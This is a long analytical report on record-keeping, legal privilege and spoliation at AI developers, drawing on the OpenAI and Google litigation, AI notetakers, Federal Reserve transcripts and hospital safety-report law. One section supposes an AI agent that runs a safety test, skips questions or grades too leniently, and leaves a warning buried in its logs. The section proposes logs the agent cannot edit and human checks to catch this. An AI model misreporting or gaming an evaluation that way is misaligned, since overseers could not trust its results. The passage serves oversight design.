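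A short note written in July 2022 could have avoided most of this dispute. It would have listed the datasets, the people who decided to delete them, the date and any business reason, and stated that the company had taken legal advice, without describing that advice. There were good reasons to delete pirated books after training. Chat GPT Is Eating the World notes that a California judge later faulted Anthropic for keeping such books in a permanent library. But the note would have helped OpenAI only if it was true. If the datasets were still in use that summer, it would have become evidence for the authors.

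### The deleted ChatGPT logs

OpenAI deleted the book datasets before anyone sued. News organisations in the same litigation, led by *The New York Times*, accuse it of destroying other evidence after the lawsuits began. They want to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, which its conversation logs would show.

On 13 May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all logs it would otherwise delete. OpenAI objected that this would compromise users' privacy, and three days later Wang (2025), in *Order*, refused to reconsider. In October the parties agreed to limit which users and countries the duty covered and for how long, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025).

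In July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court for sanctions, alleging that since the first lawsuit OpenAI had destroyed billions of conversations and compressed tens of billions more into a form nobody could search. According to their motion, the deletions continued after Wang's order and removed about a million conversations from a sample of 20 million that the parties had agreed to use. OpenAI had also told the court under oath that it could not search its logs for particular text. The News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI's witness, questioned for a second time in April 2026, showed that the company had been running such searches all along.

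The plaintiffs want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, to find that the logs show substantial copying of their articles, and to tell the jury so. The finding would be the hardest of the three to win without proof that OpenAI meant to deprive them of the evidence, although a court has more latitude when a party has disobeyed an order.

In August, OpenAI responded that the news organisations were trying to "rewrite history" and make an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). In March, Wang had put off deciding an earlier sanctions request, and there appears to have been no ruling on the July motion by early December. The News Plaintiffs also said that the authors planned a separate spoliation motion over the book data.

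Any such motion will depend on whether OpenAI expected a lawsuit in the summer of 2022. A company that claims work-product protection for a document concedes that it expected litigation when it created the document, so an opponent will argue that the company already had a duty to keep any related material it deleted that month.

### A safety memo to the general counsel

Suppose that the day before the Friday release, the developer's safety team sends the general counsel a two-page memo headed "Privileged and confidential". The memo includes the inconclusive biological score, the testers' view that the model may be over the threshold, and their request for two more weeks. In it, the team also asks whether releasing the model now would breach the company's published safety framework, and therefore California's SB 53. The general counsel answers the legal question and adds that a delay would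 let a competitor launch first.

The heading protects nothing by itself. A court will ask what the memo was for, and its parts have different purposes.

| Part of the exchange | In one memo | In separate documents |
|---|---|---|
| Score, margin of error and tests not run | The facts are not privileged, though the sentences reporting them may be if the memo mainly sought legal advice | Test report to the release committee; not privileged |
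| Testers' view of the risk and request to wait | Probably not privileged, because the executives needed them to decide on the release | The same report |
| Question about SB 53 and counsel's answer | Privileged, if kept confidential | Short email to the general counsel and her reply; privileged |
| Remark about the competitor | Business advice, so probably not privileged | Comment at the release meeting, recorded there |

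With a single memo, neither side can be sure how a judge will rule. She might let the company black out the legal question and produce the rest, or decide that the memo was mainly about the release and order all of it produced. She might also uphold the privilege claim over the whole document. If she did, the opponent could still question the testers about the score under the Supreme Court's decision in *Upjohn*, but the company would have withheld its best evidence that somebody had weighed the danger before release.

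Separate documents make it much easier to predict what will be privileged. The test report is an ordinary business record, which the company can show to a regulator or a jury. The email to the general counsel contains only what she needs to answer the legal question. Attaching the test report to the email does not make the report privileged, just as adding Kwon to a Slack channel did not protect the messages in it.

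The decision record should state that the executives took legal advice on Thursday about compliance with the framework, but not what the advice was. A sentence such as "Counsel confirmed that the release is lawful" discloses the lawyer's conclusion. If the company later shows the record to an outsider as evidence of its care, an opponent will argue that it has waived privilege over the underlying advice. Schlam Stone & Dolan (2025) quote a ruling against Tingo, a company that publicly relied on its outside lawyers' investigation to deny fraud allegations and then could not claim privilege over that investigation.

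### Should lawyers run safety reviews?

Some developers may want to put the whole review under the general counsel, who would supervise the testers and report to the executives. The best argument for this is that employees speak more candidly to company lawyers when privilege protects what they say, which persuaded the Supreme Court in *Upjohn*. Whether a test result triggers a duty under SB 53 is also a legal question. Lawyers are trained to preserve evidence and to ask who saw what.

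The protection is less reliable than it looks, however, because a developer that tests every model before release would do so with or without a lawyer. A US statute shields certain hospital safety reports, but SB 53 gives AI developers no similar protection. After the cruise-ship ruling in *Dowling*, a developer would probably struggle to persuade a court that a routine release review was protected because the general counsel chaired it.

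When privilege does protect a review, lawyers restrict who can read it, because privilege depends on confidentiality. The engineers who train the next model may therefore never learn why the last test was inconclusive. The company also has a reason to refuse to show the review to an outside evaluator, since doing so generally risks waiving privilege.

A developer that keeps its reviews privileged also loses proof of its own diligence. Directors can't use a privileged review to defend against an oversight claim without disclosing it to the shareholders. If the only careful account of a release is in the lawyers' files, the directors, like Boeing's, could have little evidence to show a judge.

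The tobacco industry is the standard cautionary example of abusing attorney-client privilege. In 2006 a federal judge in Washington, Gladys Kessler, found that the major American cigarette companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking. Their lawyers had told scientists what research to do and what to avoid, vetted their papers, and hidden documents behind baseless claims of privilege. In 1998 a Minnesota judge had applied the crime-fraud exception and ordered the companies to hand over tens of thousands of documents they claimed were privileged.

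The tobacco cases are relevant because they show how lawyers' supervision can affect research. Lawyers who choose which questions scientists may ask have a professional reason to avoid answers that would hurt their client in court. At an AI developer, that could mean never repeating the biological test, because a clear result over the threshold would be harder to defend than an inconclusive one. An AI developer that asks its general counsel to supervise a test is not committing fraud, though, and it would be unfair to compare most companies to the tobacco companies in that respect.

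Developers should therefore have the safety team do the routine review and write it up as an ordinary record, expecting outsiders to read it. They should ask lawyers specific legal questions in separate messages. The case for a lawyer-led investigation is much stronger after someone has been hurt and a claim is likely. Even then, the safety team should write its own account of what failed, so the engineers can fix it without the lawyers' file.

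## Google's deleted chats and the transcripts made by AI notetakers

In the Friday case, the tester used a chat message to ask for the biological test to be repeated. The company's chat settings mostly determine whether anyone can read that message a year later. For more than fourteen years, Google's software deleted chats after a day unless an employee chose to keep them, and three federal judges have criticized the company for it. Meeting transcription software creates the opposite problem by preserving remarks that nobody meant to put on record.

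### Google's 24-hour chats

In a September 2008 memo, Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, asked staff to "think twice" before writing about "hot topics". He also announced that instant messages would be "off the record" by default, to "help avoid inadvertent retention". *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Ad Tech)*, by the economist Edelman (2025), quotes the memo alongside later court filings and employees' messages.

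Each chat had a history setting. With history on, Google generally kept the messages for 30 days to 18 months, according to a 2023 motion by the Department of Justice. With history off, the software deleted them after 24 hours.

In a training programme called Communicate with Care, Google taught employees to discuss sensitive subjects in off-the-record chats instead of emails, because it did not retain the chats. The ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback' by its efforts* reports that the company also told them to avoid words such as "dominance" and to copy a lawyer into sensitive emails. Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Search)* reports that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, testified that he had sometimes marked emails as privileged merely to show they were confidential.

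The government gave nine pages of examples of employees avoiding saved chats. One employee suggested turning history off and added, "if i see something important, i'll note it down somewhere". That rule could have worked if Google had checked that people followed it, but the government said Google did not check. In another example, a manager under a legal hold proposed a history-off chat that would exclude a colleague because the colleague was also under a hold.

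The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020. Google told the department that a legal hold had suspended automatic deletion, but its software kept deleting chats that had history turned off until 8 February 2023. By the government's count, the volume of substantive chats from two trial witnesses rose eightfold after the deletion stopped. The increase gives some idea of how much earlier conversation is missing, but not of what people said. Google denied intending to deprive anyone of evidence and maintained that it had taken reasonable steps to preserve relevant material.

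### When a company must stop deleting

A company may delete its messages on a schedule, but it must preserve them for a lawsuit once litigation is pending or reasonably foreseeable. The *Judicature* article *Rule 37(e)* explains that the federal rule on lost electronic evidence takes this test from earlier case law and does not apply to anything lost before the duty began. A company that deletes every chat after 90 days, with no reason to expect a claim, has done nothing wrong under the rule, even if those chats would have been useful in a later lawsuit.

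Securities firms must keep business communications whether or not they expect a lawsuit. Regulators have imposed more than $2 billion in penalties since 2021 over staff use of unapproved channels, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The American laws on frontier AI contain no comparable rule.

Once litigation is foreseeable, Rule 37(e) requires reasonable steps to preserve electronic data, not perfection, though judges can expect more of a sophisticated company. The 2006 version protected companies that lost data through the "routine, good-faith operation" of a computer system. The 2015 version replaced it partly because companies were keeping too much. EDRM's *Rule 37* reproduces the drafters' explanation that courts had applied very different standards, so litigants spent too much on preservation for fear of severe sanctions.

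An adverse inference requires a finding that the company meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. With that finding, the opponent does not have to prove that the loss hurt its case. Without that finding, a judge can still let the jury hear about the missing evidence, treat particular facts as established, or bar the company from supporting a particular defence, but only as far as needed to repair the harm.

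If a developer's safety framework commits it to keeping all test records and it loses those for one model, the broken promise does not by itself prove spoliation. But a judge may infer intent if the company knew of the commitment and normally honoured it. A judge may also conclude that a company should have foreseen a lawsuit if a statute required it to keep records in order to protect a group of people and one of them was later hurt.

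When the developer releases its model on Friday, it knows the model could in principle help someone build a weapon, but that general possibility probably does not trigger the duty to preserve records, as a letter from a victim's lawyer would. A report three weeks later that a user had obtained dangerous instructions, with nobody yet hurt, is harder to classify, and a careful company would issue a legal hold then. Google's old settings would have deleted the tester's message by the Saturday evening after the release, quite possibly without anyone breaking the law.

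### How three judges responded

Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, sued Google in August 2020 over its app store. Judge James Donato concluded that Google had intentionally failed to preserve relevant chats. In the *Final Jury Instructions for Epic Trial* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023), he told jurors they had seen evidence that Google chats "were deleted with the intent to prevent their use in litigation". He allowed but did not require them to infer that the messages would have been unfavourable to Google. The jury found for Epic on every count in under four hours, according to Legal Dive, though nobody can tell how much the missing chats contributed. The Ninth Circuit rejected Google's challenges in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC* (2025).

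Judge Amit Mehta, who heard the search case, at first said he could not determine whether Google had meant to deprive the government of the chats. He ordered Google to hand over its legal-hold notices and sworn statements from 20 employees about their use of chat. In August 2024 he ruled that Google was an illegal monopolist and said he was "taken aback" by how far it went to avoid leaving written evidence for regulators and opponents in court, according to the ABA Journal. He also criticized its practice of copying lawyers into emails, which had led it to withhold tens of thousands of records that were not privileged. He imposed no sanctions because they would not change his assessment of liability, but warned that any company that relies on employees to identify and keep evidence does so "at its own peril".

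Judge Leonie Brinkema, who heard the government's case about Google's advertising technology, called Walker's memo an "incredible smoking gun" at a hearing in August 2024 and said the deletions would make it hard to give Google much credibility on questions of intent. She later wrote that Google's "systematic disregard" of the rules on preserving evidence might well be sanctionable, but she imposed no sanction. Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation* describes how plaintiffs in related advertising lawsuits in New York collected the three judges' remarks in May 2025, when they asked for permission to seek an adverse inference over the same practices.

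The outcomes differed largely because of who decided the facts. Donato had a jury, which needed instructions on how to treat the missing chats. Mehta and Brinkema decided the facts themselves, and the surviving evidence convinced them that Google was liable. A presumption about the missing chats, which matters most in a close case, would have added nothing.

Google lost all three cases despite deleting the chats. The deletions also damaged its credibility, and it could not use any deleted chats that might have helped it. An executive could still conclude from these rulings that deleting the chats was worth it, because two of the three judges imposed no penalty and Mehta observed that his case lacked the blunt messages seen in earlier antitrust cases, such as the one against Microsoft.

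The wider antitrust trouble also led pension funds to sue the directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, for failing to oversee the risk. Their complaints relied on board papers obtained under section 220. Alphabet agreed to spend $500 million over ten years on compliance and to create a new board risk committee, according to *Co-Lead Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2025) by Scott+Scott, the funds' law firm. The firm lists preservation of compliance-related communications among the settlement's benefits. Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025) reports that the court kept its power to enforce the agreement.

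Deleting messages can also prevent a company's new leaders from learning how earlier decisions were made. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. John Ray, the lawyer who became chief executive to manage its bankruptcy, told the court that one of its most pervasive failures was "the absence of lasting records of decision-making". FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had often used messaging apps set to delete automatically and had encouraged employees to do the same. Ray had to trace customers' money without those records. At an AI developer, a new safety chief could similarly be unable to learn why her predecessors had accepted an inconclusive test.

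### What an AI notetaker leaves behind

A company that used to keep only the approved minutes of a meeting can end up with many more records of it after adopting an AI notetaker. The software may store the audio and a full transcript, along with successive versions of its summary and the prompts that staff typed. Patrick Meson identifies three dangers in this on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

The transcript may contradict the minutes. Suppose an executive at the Friday meeting jokes that nobody reads the safety framework. The transcript will include the remark but, as the law firm Skadden points out, cannot convey sarcasm. The software can also attribute a remark to the wrong person. If it attributes the tester's objection to the head of safety, the company will have a document suggesting that she opposed the release, and she may have to deny it under oath.

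The company may also lose privilege, because a notetaker in a meeting with the general counsel can send her advice to an outside vendor. Delaware law protects draft minutes prepared by lawyers, but a company can't assume that it protects a draft written by software. Meson reports that the American Bar Association now advises turning notetakers off in privileged meetings.

This material also expands what the company must preserve. If it expects a lawsuit, the legal hold covers the recording and every relevant draft, including copies on a vendor's servers. Other people's lawsuits can also force a vendor to keep its copies. Goodwin notes that the order requiring OpenAI to preserve its ChatGPT logs covered conversations that users had deleted and "temporary" chats designed to disappear. The order exempted enterprise customers and those whose contracts provided for no storage. If an employee had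 pasted the Friday test results into a personal ChatGPT account, OpenAI could therefore have had to keep them for a lawsuit unrelated to her company.

### Heppner, Warner and Morgan

Three federal rulings in 2026 addressed whether a person loses confidentiality by using an AI tool. In *United States v. Heppner*, a criminal defendant in New York used a public chatbot. The court ruled in February that the resulting documents were neither privileged nor work product, because the chatbot was not a lawyer, its terms allowed the provider to share users' data, and no lawyer had directed the work.

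A week earlier, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan court had ruled that the chatbot queries and drafts of a plaintiff suing without a lawyer were protected work product, and that giving them to ChatGPT did not waive the protection. According to Meson, the court in *Morgan v. V2X*, in Colorado, similarly treated AI as a tool whose use does not by itself waive that protection.

Goodwin attributes the different outcomes in *Heppner* and *Warner* to the different rules for attorney-client privilege and work-product protection. Disclosure to almost any third party can end the privilege, but work-product protection generally ends only when the material reaches an adversary or is likely to. This explains much of the difference but not all of it, because the *Heppner* court also refused work-product protection on the ground that no lawyer had asked for the documents. That requirement fitted Warner's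 case poorly, since she was acting as her own lawyer. A company sued in a civil case could point out that Rule 26 protects material a party prepares itself, but its opponent would cite *Heppner*, so the cautious course is to have counsel direct the work in writing.

None of these cases concerned a notetaker at a business meeting. A transcript of a developer's routine release meeting would probably not be work product in any of these courts. At most, the company might withhold passages in which someone asked the general counsel for advice, and it should assume that an opponent could obtain the rest.

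### Krafton's chatbot

Conversations with a chatbot can also become evidence of why someone made a decision. Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought a studio under a contract that could require it to pay the sellers another $250 million if the business did well. The sellers accused Krafton of making changes to avoid paying, and Krafton argued that the contract allowed the changes and that it had sound business reasons for them. The evidence included conversations in which Krafton's chief executive asked a chatbot to help him plan how to avoid the payment.

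The Delaware Court of Chancery ruled against Krafton in March 2026. According to Skadden, the court quoted the conversations as evidence of motive and noted that some of the logs had been deleted. Kobre & Kim's *Managing AI Governance Risks as U.S. Courts Expand Scrutiny of Corporate Decision-Making* (2026) describes the exchanges as a "real-time window" into how management weighed its options. They were used much as Greg Brockman's journal was in the OpenAI case, but an employer may hold the logs and be able to search them.

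If one of the developer's executives asked a chatbot on Friday for reasons to release the model despite the test, she might only have been trying out an argument, but a plaintiff would call it a search for a pretext. If she also asked for the strongest case against release, the log would help her.

### Minutes or an adopted summary

A company that follows Goodwin's advice keeps only the approved minutes and deletes recordings, transcripts and drafts on a fixed schedule, with an automatic exception for legal holds. Deleting on a regular schedule looks much less suspicious than deleting soon after bad news. But the minutes may be wrong or leave out an objection, as Blue Bell's left out listeria, and nobody can check them once the transcript is gone. The policy also fails if the company forgets to suspend deletion when a claim appears, or lets each employee decide what to keep, as Google did.

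Meson suggests an alternative for routine meetings where people already rely on the AI summary. A named person reviews one version, corrects it and formally adopts it. The company then locks that version and lets the raw material expire, so no fuller summary remains to contradict the official one. But a busy reviewer may approve a summary after skimming it, and the software's mistakes then become the company's own account. An AI summary is also likely to include more remarks than careful minutes would, which gives the company more to explain later.

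For a release meeting, it is better to have a person write a short decision record and to keep the transcript for perhaps two weeks. Everyone who attended, including the tester, should receive the draft in time to correct it against the transcript. The company would have to hand over the transcript if a claim arose within those two weeks, but that risk is worth accepting to catch a missing objection before it is lost. Anyone using a notetaker should also check that the participants have agreed to it, since some states require everyone's consent to a recording.

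### When AI agents do the safety work

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Suppose the developer used one to run the biological test, grade the answers and write the summary that the executives read on Friday. The case for deleting meeting transcripts does not apply to this agent's logs, because people witnessed the meeting, while the logs may be the only evidence of how the agent produced the score. If the agent skipped a batch of questions or graded answers too leniently, the summary might not show it.

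The developer should therefore treat the logs as test data and keep them as long as it keeps the results. For companies that have signed the EU Code, a sensible minimum is ten years, the period the Code sets for descriptions of evaluations.

| Material | Treatment | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's version, instructions and permissions | Keep with the results | Lets another team repeat or challenge the test |
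| Questions, raw answers and scores, including abandoned runs | Keep with the results; restrict access to dangerous content | Reveals omissions and grading errors |
| Log of the agent's actions and of any human intervention | Keep where the agent cannot edit or delete it | Reveals skipped steps and changed settings |
| The summary the executives read | Keep that exact version with the decision record | Establishes what they knew |
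| Unused drafts of the summary | Delete on the normal schedule, unless a legal hold applies | Avoids several competing accounts |

A person also has to take responsibility for the result. Directors can question the officers and experts they rely on, and those people answer for their work, but Goodwin points out that AI output comes with no such accountability. The record should therefore list which employee checked the agent's work and what she checked, such as a sample of 50 graded answers, because her name alone would prove little if she had only read the summary.

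The hardest case is a warning that nobody reads. If the agent had noted on page 900 of its log that the score was probably over the threshold, the executives could truthfully say they had not known. An injured person's lawyer would reply that the company had built a system that detected the danger but did not alert anyone. Developers can avoid this by having the software send such warnings to a named person, who must record what they did about each one before the release goes ahead.

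## Federal Reserve transcripts, hospital safety reports and the chilling effect

Companies that delete their chats or put lawyers in charge of safety reviews often argue that people won't speak freely if outsiders may one day read their words. The chilling effect is the tendency of people to say or write less, or something different, because they expect to be quoted later. The argument against keeping records is that staff who expect disclosure will be less frank, and the company will therefore make worse decisions.

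In the Friday case, the tester would have to suspect that a lawyer might one day read her chat message aloud in court, and so ask for the repeat test in a corridor or not ask at all. The executives would then have to release a model that they would have held back if they had read her request. But she may never think about lawsuits, she may write a more careful message instead, or the executives may release the model whatever she writes.

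Each step needs different evidence. A survey could find out whether staff expect disclosure. Testing whether they are less frank requires comparing what they say in private with what they say on the record, and private conversations rarely leave a transcript. The claim about decisions is the hardest to test, because it requires a measure of decision quality other than how often people disagreed. An accident at the US central bank in 1993 gave economists unusually good evidence about frankness and some evidence about decisions.

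### The Federal Reserve's tapes

The Federal Open Market Committee sets American interest rates. Its seven Washington-based governors and 12 regional bank presidents all join the discussion, but only 12 of the 19 vote at a time. Since the 1970s, staff had taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, while a congressman was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open, most members learned that staff had kept typed transcripts of the discussions. The Federal Reserve agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new ones.

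As Federal Reserve chairman, Alan Greenspan warned Congress against promptly publishing records of the Fed's policy meetings. He said members tested ideas on each other and rejected many of them, and could not do so if their half-formed thoughts would soon be public. He feared that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested whether publishing transcripts made members more reluctant to disagree. Their data cover 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997 and include whether each member objected aloud to Greenspan's proposal, even if they later voted for it. Members voiced less disagreement after the change to publication. Meade and Stasavage (2004), a working paper of the same title, had reported this decline for both the current interest rate and the committee's stated leaning for the future.

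*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) measures the change using 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. Before November 1993, 29% of the rates governors recommended differed from the chairman's by at least a quarter of a percentage point. Afterwards, the average governor disagreed about ten percentage points less often, and the average regional president about four points less often.

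Formal votes would have revealed little of this. Over the whole period, 22% of the recommendations members voiced differed from the final decision, but only 7% of formal votes were dissents. Meade (2005) cites a similar gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where justices dissented in 40% of their private conference votes and 9% of their published decisions. In May 1998 Cathy Minehan, president of the Boston bank, argued for tighter policy and then voted to leave rates alone. *Agree to Disagree* (Tsang and Yang, 2023) uses her example to show how much disagreement is missing from dissent votes. A developer's release committee that records only its votes could likewise leave most of its objections out of the record.

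### Fewer questions, more numbers

The fall in disagreement could have other causes. The economy changed during the 1990s, new members with academic backgrounds joined, and the Federal Reserve began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed some short interruptions. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) addresses this by comparing newer members with veterans at the same meetings. Newer members are still building their reputations and should react more strongly to publication, whereas a change in the economy affects everyone.

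The study covers the 19 members who were serving when the news broke, from four years before to four years after. It counts words, statements, questions and numbers, and uses software to sort the discussion into topics. The table gives the changes as percentages of the average before November 1993. The last column is the difference between a newer member's reaction and that of a colleague with 20 more years at the Federal Reserve.

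| Part of the meeting and measure | Average member | Newer member compared with a veteran |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion of the economy: numbers cited | +53% | +48% |
| Discussion of the economy: questions | No clear change | No clear difference |
| Policy debate: words spoken | +30% | No clear difference |
| Policy debate: separate statements | −16% | −34% |
| Policy debate: questions | −29% | −52% |
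| Policy debate: numbers cited | +45% | +78% |
| Policy debate: estimated chance of not dissenting | No clear change | +3.5% |

Members prepared for weeks for the discussion of the economy, and after the change newer members brought more data to it and covered more topics. In the policy debate that followed, Greenspan usually spoke first and the others had to respond. After the change, newer members asked fewer questions in that debate, kept to fewer topics and gave their views in a few long statements. Hansen and colleagues found no comparable pattern when they repeated the analysis with an invented change in October 1990, which makes it less likely that newer members were already moving toward this behavior.

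The evidence on dissent is weaker than the evidence on questions. Newer members became only slightly more likely than veterans to go along with Greenspan, and this result lost statistical significance when Hansen and colleagues used a different number of topics. They also found no significant difference between newer members and veterans when they used Meade and Stasavage's measure of dissent. Publication clearly changed how members talked and probably made some of them less willing to object, but the size of that second effect is uncertain.

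### Did the decisions get worse?

Greenspan expected publication to damage decisions as well as discussion. Hansen and colleagues looked for signs of this by measuring influence, reasoning that if a member's remarks contain useful information, other members should later take up the same topics. After 1993, newer members' topics became better predictors of what others, including Greenspan, went on to discuss. Hansen and colleagues infer that newer members' extra preparation outweighed their greater conformity, but they don't claim that interest-rate policy improved.

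Iaryczower and colleagues tried to measure the quality of the recommendations directly. They built a model in which the economy needs either higher or lower rates, members have imperfect information and biases, and each wants to look like an impartial expert. They estimated how often each member's recommendation fitted the state of the economy. Publication made recommendations less accurate in booms but more accurate in recessions and overall. Members who habitually favoured high or low rates moved towards the middle because they didn't want to look biased.

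This is the best evidence on the last step of the argument, and it contradicts Greenspan's prediction. But it depends heavily on the model. Nobody can observe the correct interest rate, so Iaryczower and colleagues use forecasts and the members' own recommendations to infer which policy the economy needed. Someone who thinks the model leaves out an important part of the committee's work, such as testing bad ideas in order to reject them, has good reason to doubt the result.

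Publication may also have moved frank discussion out of the meeting. In *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, Swank, Swank and Visser (2006) argue that experts who want to look competent will hide their disagreements, so a committee that must publish its transcripts will settle them in private beforehand. Publication changes little if every member attends the earlier gathering, but if some are absent, the others settle the decision with less information. Swank and colleagues consider this worse for the public than an official meeting whose proceedings are kept secret.

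Greenspan visited the governors individually in the week before a meeting to explain his views, and they worked in the same buildings in Washington. The larger fall in governors' disagreement would be expected if they had settled some differences beforehand, although Iaryczower and colleagues attribute it to governors' greater concern for their reputations. Private talks don't explain everything, since the differences between newer members and veterans grew larger when Hansen and colleagues left out all the governors except Greenspan.

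Members of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee debated freely on the first day of their meeting and read out prepared positions on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years, but not of the first. A release committee could similarly discuss a decision without a permanent transcript, then have each member write down their position and reasons for the decision record.

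### How far this applies to an AI developer

A Federal Reserve policymaker knows that the public will be able to read transcripts of her meetings after five years, with each speaker named. An engineer's messages at an AI developer reach outsiders only if someone sues, an investigator asks for them or a colleague leaks them. The engineer may hardly think about disclosure unless the company reminds her, as Google did when it trained staff to move sensitive discussions to disappearing chats.

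Another difference is that interest-rate setters risked their reputations but not a damages award. If a released model causes serious harm, the company pays the damages, and the tester who asked for another two weeks may be vindicated. The executives who turned her down have the most to fear from her message. Pressure on her to keep quiet is therefore more likely to come from a manager or a communications policy, both of which the company can address, than from her own fear of litigation.

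The gain in preparation may not fully carry over to AI developers. A Federal Reserve member who arrived with good data could expect historians and journalists to see it, whereas an opponent's lawyer searches a company's records for the most damaging sentence. Directors still have a strong reason to prepare, because judges check board minutes for evidence that directors asked hard questions and got real answers, as in the case against Boeing's directors, but staff don't get that benefit from their chats.

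Employees can also avoid the record far more easily than the Federal Reserve's members, who could not switch off the tape. Google's staff could switch off their chat history, and Ilya Sutskever used disappearing email to send OpenAI's directors his memo about Sam Altman. These examples support the idea that people move frank discussion elsewhere when they fear exposure, but they don't show that the discussion stopped. If a company responds to lawsuits by banning written warnings, the same conversations may continue without leaving evidence.

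### A legal shield for hospital reports

Legislators can also respond to the chilling effect by keeping certain records out of court. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, estimated that medical errors in hospitals killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year. It argued that staff would report more mistakes if the reports could not be used against them. Congress acted on this argument in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005.

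Under the Act, a hospital may work with a patient safety organization, an outside body that collects reports from many hospitals and looks for common causes. The Act protects reports that the hospital prepares for that body and sends to it, the body's own analysis, and the hospital's deliberations within its reporting system. Patients who sue generally cannot obtain this material in federal or state court, and neither can people who file freedom-of-information requests. The hospital may not punish an employee for reporting in good faith.

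The protection does not cover the patient's medical record, billing and discharge information, or any other original record. It also does not cover anything the hospital collects or keeps separately from the reporting system, so sending a copy to the outside body does not protect the original. A judge can release protected material for a criminal trial if it contains important evidence of a crime that is not reasonably available elsewhere.

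The hardest disputes concern reports that state law already requires. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), the estate of Luvetta Goff, who had died after complications from spinal surgery at the University of Kentucky's hospital, asked for an incident report that a nurse had written on the day of the operation. The hospital had put the report in its protected system, but Kentucky's rules required hospitals to keep incident reports, and the state's Supreme Court held that the Act did not shield information that the hospital had to record anyway. Two years later the court softened its position, allowing hospitals to keep state-required reports in the protected system and telling judges to look inside it only if a hospital had not met its duties to the state.

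Florida's voters had gone further in 2004 by giving patients a right under the state constitution to see records of "adverse medical incidents". In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), the family of a woman who had suffered a severe neurological injury asked for the hospital's incident reports. The hospital handed over some and claimed that the federal Act protected the rest. The Florida Supreme Court ruled that the Act did not cover records that state law required and did not override the constitutional right.

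In 2016 the federal health department had also advised hospitals that the Act does not protect a record they make to satisfy an outside requirement. The federal appeals court that covers Florida read the protection more broadly in *In re BayCare Medical Group* (2024), holding that a document can qualify even if the hospital did not make it solely for the patient safety organization. State courts don't have to follow that ruling, so a hospital's protection can depend on which court hears the case. The hospital therefore can't be certain who will be able to read a report when a nurse writes it.

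### The privilege that judges created

Before Congress acted, some judges had already protected such records. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a patient's estate asked for the minutes of meetings at which staff had reviewed the patient's treatment. The federal trial judge in Washington refused. He reasoned that doctors would not criticize each other honestly if their remarks could become evidence in a malpractice suit, and that patients would suffer. Lawyers call this protection the self-critical analysis privilege, and companies in other industries soon asked for it.

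Most federal courts have been reluctant to extend the self-critical analysis privilege. In *Dowling*, a case about a ship's officer who slipped on deck, the Ninth Circuit listed what a company would have to show if the privilege existed at all. The document must contain the company's own critical analysis, the public must have a strong interest in the free flow of such information, and disclosure must be likely to restrict that flow. The company must also have expected the document to stay confidential and kept it so. The court found that routine safety reviews did not meet this test because disclosure seemed unlikely to stop companies from conducting them.

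The U.S. Supreme Court had taken a similar approach in *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), when the university tried to withhold professors' confidential reviews of a colleague in a discrimination case. The justices accepted that some reviewers might become less candid, but thought others would support their judgments with specific examples. Newer members of the interest-rate committee similarly started citing more numbers in 1993.

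Nearly every state has a statute protecting doctors' reviews of each other's work, so hospitals depend much less on *Bredice* than they once did. AI developers have no such statute, and attorney-client privilege covers only their requests for legal advice.

### Did protection make hospitals safer?

Evidence that these shields increased reporting is thin. In 2012 the health department's inspector general estimated that hospitals' incident systems had missed 86% of the events that harmed a sample of Medicare patients. Staff had not recognized most of the events in the sample as reportable, a problem that legal protection does not address. The patients were in hospital in 2008, before the federal Act had much time to work, but most states already protected hospital reviews.

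Susan Scheutzow, a health lawyer, compared states' laws in 1999 and found no sign that stronger protection for doctors' reviews of one another led hospitals to report more disciplinary action against doctors. This measure is narrow because hospitals may hold frank reviews that end without discipline.

The inspector general returned to the subject in 2019 and found that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organization, and almost all of those hospitals said that doing so was valuable. Their answers are encouraging, but they don't establish how much the legal protection contributed, because the hospitals had chosen to join and also received advice and comparisons with other hospitals. Nobody appears to have shown that the Act reduced deaths or injuries.

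Some evidence suggests that lawsuits can help hospitals find errors. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor, surveyed more than 400 people who manage risk and quality in American hospitals and found that many used malpractice claims to discover errors their own systems had missed. Hospitals had also become more open with patients during years when they still faced lawsuits. Her respondents may have described their own institutions too favorably, but their answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that litigation always suppresses safety information.

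### The "6D effect"

*The 6D effect*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, makes the opposite argument. The title stands for "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangers". It is hard to hold a company liable for a risk if nobody can prove it knew about the risk. A written warning supplies that proof, so one email from an employee can make the company more cautious. The post therefore urges employees to insist on discussing dangers in writing, and developers to adopt explicit policies for documenting these discussions.

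On this argument, the tester's message in the Friday case could make the release less likely because the executives know a jury might see it. The argument also depends on people responding to the prospect of disclosure, but it concerns the reader of the warning instead of its writer.

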